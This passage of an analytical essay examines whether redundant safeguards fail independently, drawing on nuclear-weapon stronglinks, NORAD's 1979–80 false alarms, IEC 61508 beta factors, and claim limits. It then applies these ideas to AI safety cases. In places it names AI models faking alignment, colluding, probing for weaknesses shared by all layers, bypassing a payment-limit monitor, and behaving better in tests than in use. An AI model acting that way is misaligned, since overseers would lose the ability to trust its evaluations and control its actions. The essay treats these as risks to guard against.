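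Jo and colleagues' reanalysis is partial counter-evidence, since correlations shrank once the baseline accounted for question difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain their trend, but their test is rougher. Their results also come from multiple-choice questions and from judges that relied on their own knowledge. They did not test setups in which two models argue before a judge or a checker examines each step of an answer.

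### Several safeguards on one model

Developers also put several safeguards on the same model so that if one fails another may hold, an approach safety engineers call defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

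As with stronglinks, one rare shared cause is enough to invalidate the first figure. If a condition that arises one time in 100 defeats all ten techniques, they fail together at least that often.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
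- *Weak-to-strong generalization*: a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside the model that go with a trait such as honesty, and adjust them.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result.
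- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then asked which of seven conditions might make each technique fail. In the table below, "unclear" includes a few cases where their text contradicts their own table.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
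| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow harmful training makes the model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
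| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| The model generalizes dangerously from its alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization appear together in five of the seven rows, so a developer who combined all three would gain much less protection than three independent layers would give. These three techniques are also the easiest to use, because they fit the way developers already train models. Debate and representation engineering share only the last row, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

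Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It uses reasoning and earlier research instead of new experiments, and it leaves out monitoring and testing, which developers also count as layers. It contains no probabilities, so it does not show how often two techniques would fail together. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions, as programs with the same fault did.

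Different weaknesses do not guarantee independent failures either, because the condition that defeats one method may bring about the condition that defeats another. If a sudden jump in capability also made models more likely to deceive their trainers early on, debate and representation engineering could both fail, for different reasons.

There is some direct evidence that safeguards can be less different than their designers intended. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed unlearning as a complement to training the model to refuse harmful requests, but others found that the two methods worked in similar ways.

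A malicious user or a capable model might also look for a weakness that every layer of AI safeguards shares, and even accurate average failure rates would then be a poor guide to how often all the layers fail together. Stronglinks mostly do not have this problem, because a fire does not look for the weakest point in a warhead.

### Two kinds of sensor

The US missile attack warning system is probably the closest working counterpart to two unlike stronglinks. It uses *dual phenomenology*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. Neither source is good enough alone. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the system after the false alarms of 1979 and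 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they explain that the satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. In 1979 officers held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have been a threat to North America.

Most things that fool radar do not fool infrared satellites, and vice versa. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have seen no launch. But both can correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be heading toward the United States.

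As with stronglinks, requiring both signals makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars detect them several minutes after the satellites do. Waiting for the radars reduces the risk of responding to a false alarm but leaves less time to respond to a real attack. The requirement can also be a matter of degree. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how US Strategic Command, which now controls the nuclear forces, uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level of a possible missile event.

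### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The two kinds of sensor were physically independent, but much of their data went through the same computers. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, analyzed the data in Colorado and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and to two Pentagon command posts. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD.

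On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing got into NORAD's live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies, because they could also see data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the warning was false, though ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off.

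Investigators never fully explained the fault. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce it and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

The alarms of 1980 came from equipment further along the same path. A small computer at NORAD put warning data into messages for the other command posts. To check the lines, it constantly sent messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On May 28, June 3 and June 6, it replaced some of the zeros with twos. On June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. It later showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the radars that watched for land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own display showed no missiles, because its data took another route.

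The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, says that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because there were no sensor indications. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. The radars for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so the Strategic Air Command could not check their data for itself, but it did have the direct satellite feed, which should have shown any launches first.

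NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. If the command posts had received only NORAD's processed output, better sensors could not have reduced that rate. The officers could identify the error because some of the data bypassed the shared equipment.

NORAD's first repair was a program meant to recognize the fault if it happened again, but it didn't prevent the alarm of June 6. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had also been required to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack, but under the new procedures the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors, under most conditions.

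GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed NORAD's other changes in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million, stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines, and added a display of what it was sending out. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO later testified that false events had not stopped. It also listed as a problem that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently. Such differences can confuse officers in a crisis, but they also make it less likely that every command post will show the same false attack.

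Officials disagreed about how well the system had worked. Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring overall, but after the third alarm of 1980 he wrote that he had less confidence in the computers and considered the situation "very serious". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the result might have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time, because the sensors would have shown real launches that seemed to support the false display.

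### AI that combines sensor data

A program that combines data from several sensors into one assessment would have the role that NORAD's computers had in 1980. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, expect US warning systems to use AI for this. They think it would reduce false alarms, confirm threats faster and help distinguish warheads from decoys. They report that Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI is "central" to modernizing these systems and that people will make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

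Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that this integration has already begun. They cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear laboratories. But they describe that work as research and model evaluation, which does not show that AI is processing warning data.

Richter and Tom (2026) discuss the loss of independence in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an article about China. China has infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require confirmation from both. But Chinese military researchers have published methods that use machine learning to combine data from several sensors into one verdict. Richter and Tom argue that this can make it harder to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor, and that operators short of time may trust a confident combined verdict instead of waiting for two separate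 ones.

They acknowledge that combining data also reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. Their evidence comes mostly from research papers and military textbooks, which do not reveal China's actual rules for launching weapons, and they say those rules are difficult to assess with high confidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite warning and a radar warning are each 100 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If false warnings from the two sensors are independent, the two together are 10,000 times as likely during an attack. If every false satellite warning comes with a false radar warning, because the same faulty computer produces both, the second warning adds nothing and the pair is only 100 times as likely. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before the warnings, it is about 1% after them in the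 first case and 0.01% in the second. A program that wrongly assumed independence would therefore overstate the chance of an attack a hundredfold.

Richter and Tom list signs that would suggest China has kept two separate confirmations. Two of these signs are a combined verdict that is only advisory and a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor. Separate algorithms would preserve more independence than a single one, and officers could compare their outputs as they compared the sensor displays in 1980. But nobody has recordings of a real mass attack, so developers would probably train both algorithms on test launches and simulations. If they used the same simulations for both, an error in how those simulations represent an attack could carry over to both algorithms, even though one used infrared data and the other used radar.

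## What can be claimed when independence is unproven

Engineers who can't show that two safeguards fail independently can still claim a failure probability for the pair, though it will be higher than the product of the two individual probabilities. Reliability engineers call each safeguard a *channel* and each occasion on which it has to work a *demand*. For a stronglink, the demand is an accident. In a reactor shutdown system with two channels, either one can stop the reactor.

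The table shows what engineers can claim under different approaches when each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. C, set here at 10⁻⁵, is an allowance for causes that defeat both channels. In the last row, the second channel has a 1% chance of containing a flaw.

| Approach | Formula | What engineers have to justify | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | p² | The failures are unrelated | 10⁻⁶ |
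| No assumption | p | Only the figure for one channel | at most 10⁻³ |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | βp + ((1 − β)p)² | The value of β | 10⁻⁴ |
| Claim limit | C + p² | C covers every shared cause | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Possibly perfect channel | C + p × P(flaw) | C, and the chance that the second channel has any flaw | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

### The beta factor

The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures always disables both channels, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, these shared failures have probability βp. With p = 10⁻³, the probability that both channels fail is about 10⁻⁴ for β = 0.1, 10⁻⁵ for β = 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for β = 0.001.

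Many industries get β from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes its method. Engineers answer a checklist of questions, each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. This value is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that decides whether to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices, such as valves, that carry out the action. The questions ask, for example, whether the channels' cables run separately, whether their sensors use different physical principles, and whether their designers worked without contact.

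Even a perfect score does not justify multiplying the failure probabilities. With β at 0.5%, two logic channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³ fail together with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶, six times the product.

The checklist is crude. Hauge and colleagues point out that engineers usually have to improve several answers before β changes, so better separation of two channels may not lower it. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard does not explain where its scores come from, which leaves no principled way to add questions. They propose 33 more questions and a different scoring method, in which the highest possible β is 10%, 20% or 30% depending on whether the organization's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor, so this one judgment can triple the result.

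The standard's third edition is in preparation. The draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), had a planned publication date of September 7, 2026. The draft of Part 6 (IEC, 2025) still covers common-cause failure in annexes that give guidance rather than requirements.

Values from practice are higher than the checklist suggests. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to identify failures that shared a cause. Their new values range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an earlier handbook. They conclude that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) used the study to update the handbook's values in *Reliability Data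 for Safety Equipment*.

Even with good records, β is hard to estimate. Among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 54 had a dangerous hidden failure. Thirteen of these failures came from three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Counting all 13 gives a β of 24%, while treating each event as a double failure gives 13%. Neither method accounts for whether the transmitters that failed together were backing each other up, so both may overstate β for a redundant pair.

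This approach is a poor fit for two stronglinks. Hauge and colleagues describe causes such as sand wearing out similar valves in one pipe and a technician miscalibrating every transmitter on a vessel. These are problems of similar parts in daily service, and nobody has comparable records of stronglinks failing in accidents.

β also changes as channels improve. In the programming contest data, the benefit of pairing implies a β of about 0.6% for programs that failed on one in 10,000 inputs, and about 0.05% for programs that failed on one in 10 million. Using the first value for the better programs would have been too pessimistic, but in other cases the error could be optimistic.

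### Caps on the claim

A regulator can avoid estimating the dependence by refusing to accept claims of very small failure probabilities. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that UK assessors commonly impose a *claim limit* of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on any system, and cites a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure in UK civil nuclear systems.

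They interpret the limit as a permanent allowance for doubt about matters that affect both channels, such as whether anyone understood the safety requirements correctly. If C is the probability that something of this kind is wrong, and D is the probability that the system fails otherwise, the total is

C + (1 − C) × D.

For two channels that each have a failure probability of 10⁻³, a designer who assumes independence for everything outside C can claim about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A β of 1% gives the same figure here, but the gap between the two methods grows as the channels become more reliable. At 10⁻⁴ each, a β of 1% gives about 10⁻⁶, while the claim limit still gives 10⁻⁵.

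By this convention, nobody could claim Walske's one in a million for a pair of stronglinks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a reactor designer can also take credit for how rarely the safety system is needed. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in 100 years (an invented figure), a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand becomes 10⁻⁷ per year. But Walske's limit assumes that the accident has already happened. The cap also reflects how far assessors trust their own analysis, not a measured failure rate, so it doesn't show that real stronglinks miss their target.

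The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies less on a numerical cap. It requires applicants to assess what would happen if a common-cause failure disabled a digital safety system. Its older policy called for a diverse backup if the plant could not otherwise cope with that failure. In 2023 the Commission revised the policy to also let applicants use risk estimates to justify other measures.

### Why testing cannot settle it

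Some industries need failure probabilities far below any claim limit. Littlewood and Rushby explain the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If ten systems can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each of those 100 ways must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for no catastrophe to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

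Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, showed that it is impractical to confirm very low failure probabilities by testing. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour flight has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

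Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to calculate how many faults developers would have to remove to reach this level. Finding the last one would take 19 to 66 years, even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than real operation and the software received only one input a minute in operation.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions does not avoid the problem unless their failures are known to be independent. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and vote once a second, the system failure probability would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour with independent failures. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

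Testing cannot justify assuming independence either. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, engineers would have about an 8% chance of seeing a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore reveal dependence when programs fail often enough for joint failures to appear, but they can't establish independence for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli saw one remaining hope, a formula for the system's failure probability that uses only quantities engineers can estimate with a moderate amount of testing.

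### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's result comes close to that. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults, and the system's failure probability was required to be 10⁻³ or lower. The backup system was hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have been possible to argue that it had no design faults.

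Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

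P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities goes wrong because both concern the same demand, which may be hard for both channels. But whether B contains a flaw doesn't vary from demand to demand. If A's failure probability and B's probability of being flawed are known, learning that A failed on this demand doesn't change the probability that B is flawed. The bound already accounts for any correlation between the failures of A and a flawed B, because it assumes that a flawed B fails whenever A does.

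With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. This is an average over two possibilities, and any single system is in one or the other. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails through a design fault, and a 1% chance that B is flawed, in which case the pair could fail as often as A alone, once in 1,000 demands.

The bound also gives no benefit if channel B is known to fail, even on only one demand in 1,000, because B is then certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. Evidence for channel A can come from tests that match real operation, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. For channel B, engineers need a precise specification of the critical safety properties, a proof (ideally checked by machine) that the channel satisfies them, and tests without any failures. If B fails even one test during the final assessment, engineers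 can no longer claim that it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that developers must replace the whole channel.

They think values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. This is the least well-supported part of the method. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but p_B must also include the possibility that the specification is wrong.

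Some errors would defeat both channels, and these go into C. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft used whichever of its two fuel computers it judged healthier, and the one it chose had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the control system and its backup alarm failed because the designers were mistaken about what made a computer healthy.

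With C = 10⁻⁵, the claim for the pair becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels could at most halve this. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

Dependence can also come from assessors' uncertainty about p_A and p_B, because their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails more often in testing than they expected, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers were careful, with p_A = 0.0002 and p_B = 0.002, or careless, with p_A = 0.0018 and p_B = 0.018. The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which multiply to 10⁻⁵, but the average of the products is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a conservative C can absorb the difference. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later return to the problem in *Modelling the probability of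 failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which considers a "quasi-perfect" channel, one whose failure probability is small enough to be practically equivalent to perfection.

Littlewood and Rushby also cite a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that requires no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³, and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻³, they can be at least 90% confident that the pair fails less than once in a million demands. The one-in-a-million figure is the product of the two bounds, and the 10% doubt is the sum of the two 5% doubts. But the result places no limit on how unreliable the pair may be in the other 10% of cases.

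### Weaklinks and physical principles

The argument for a weaklink resembles the argument for a possibly perfect channel. Donnell bases the weaklink argument on "first principles of physics and chemistry". A material's melting temperature, like a flaw in a program, does not depend on which accident occurs.

Donnell relies on principles for reasons close to Butler and Finelli's. He writes that engineers cannot "test in" safety because destructive tests are too expensive, the facilities for some conditions don't exist, and no number of tests would cover all the uncertainty about accidents. The laboratories therefore mark safety-critical features for stricter control of design changes, materials and manufacturing, which lowers the chance that a weaklink differs from its design.

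In a fire, one could treat the weaklink as channel B. The probability of losing safety would then be at most the stronglinks' failure probability multiplied by the probability that the weaklink has a flaw, such as a bad alloy or a position that heats up too slowly. But a perfect weaklink would have to fail before the stronglinks in every fire, and manufactured parts vary. In one example by Helton and colleagues, the stronglink still failed first with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, even though nothing was wrong with either design. A weaklink also protects only in the accidents that trigger it, while a perfect shutdown channel works on every demand.

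One could also try to treat a stronglink as the possibly perfect channel. Engineers would then need to defend a probability of one in 1,000 that the stronglink would fail in even one of the possible accidents that leave the weaklinks intact. This is far stronger than claiming that it fails in one of every 1,000 accidents. Donnell's preference for few and passive safety features would make the stronger claim easier to support, but a device with 250 parts is harder to call perfect than a small program with a proof of correctness.

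### Arguments about trained models

Littlewood and Rushby make their calculation part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that lists the losses to avoid, sets a tolerable frequency for each, and supports these claims with evidence. Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to AI systems, where the same question about dependence arises whenever a case relies on more than one model or safeguard.

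One approach is to test for independence and, if the test supports it, multiply the failure probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for two image classifiers that look for obstacles on the track for driverless freight trains. It first excludes shared problems that at least one channel would detect and report. It then identifies the pixels that were essential to each classifier's decision. If the two sets of pixels are statistically independent, the paper concludes that the classifiers miss obstacles independently, so their error rates can be multiplied.

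This inference is doubtful because two classifiers can rely on different parts of an image and still both miss an obstacle in fog, without either reporting the fog as a fault. The test also has limited power, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, and a correlation too small for it to detect could make joint misses many times as common as the product predicts.

Dependence is less of a problem when every part has to work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) analyzes AI agents that must all behave correctly for a task to succeed. The chance that two agents both succeed is again the product of their separate chances plus a covariance. If the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, the covariance is positive and the product understates the chance of success. For two agents that each succeed on 99.9% of tasks, at least one fails on 0.1999% of tasks if they are independent, but on only 0.1%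 if they always fail together. A developer can add the two failure probabilities and claim a failure rate of at most 0.2%, which holds for any dependence. When one agent is the other's backup, as with two stronglinks, a tendency to fail together makes the product of their failure probabilities understate the chance that both fail.

For backups, developers can estimate a beta factor by running both models on the same tasks. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested had a β of about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the students' programs. With a β of 0.12, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together about 1.2 times in 10,000. As with the valves, a value estimated on one kind of task may not apply to another.

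A claim limit would be easy to adopt for safeguards on a single AI model, but 10⁻⁵ is probably far too low, given the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai found. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance of a condition that would defeat every safeguard has to set C at 10⁻².

A large trained model has known errors, so it can't be the possibly perfect channel, but it can be channel A, with a small conventional program as channel B. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments, and a short program blocks any transfer above $1,000 that a person has not approved. If the agent attempts such a transfer on one task in 1,000, the program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and C is 10⁻⁵, the claim is again 2 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby note that software can generate such monitors automatically from a formal specification. They also account for false alarms, which here would be legitimate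 payments that the program blocks.

The bound holds even for an agent that looks for the program's flaw, because it already assumes that a flawed channel B fails whenever A does. It no longer holds if the agent can alter or bypass the program, since B would then not be the channel that the developers proved correct. The estimate of p_A would also be too low if the agent behaves better in tests than in use. A developer who can't trust that estimate at all would have to set p_A to 1, which leaves a claim of about one in 100. The method works only for rules precise enough to prove something about, such as a payment limit, and nobody can yet write a formal specification of harmful advice.
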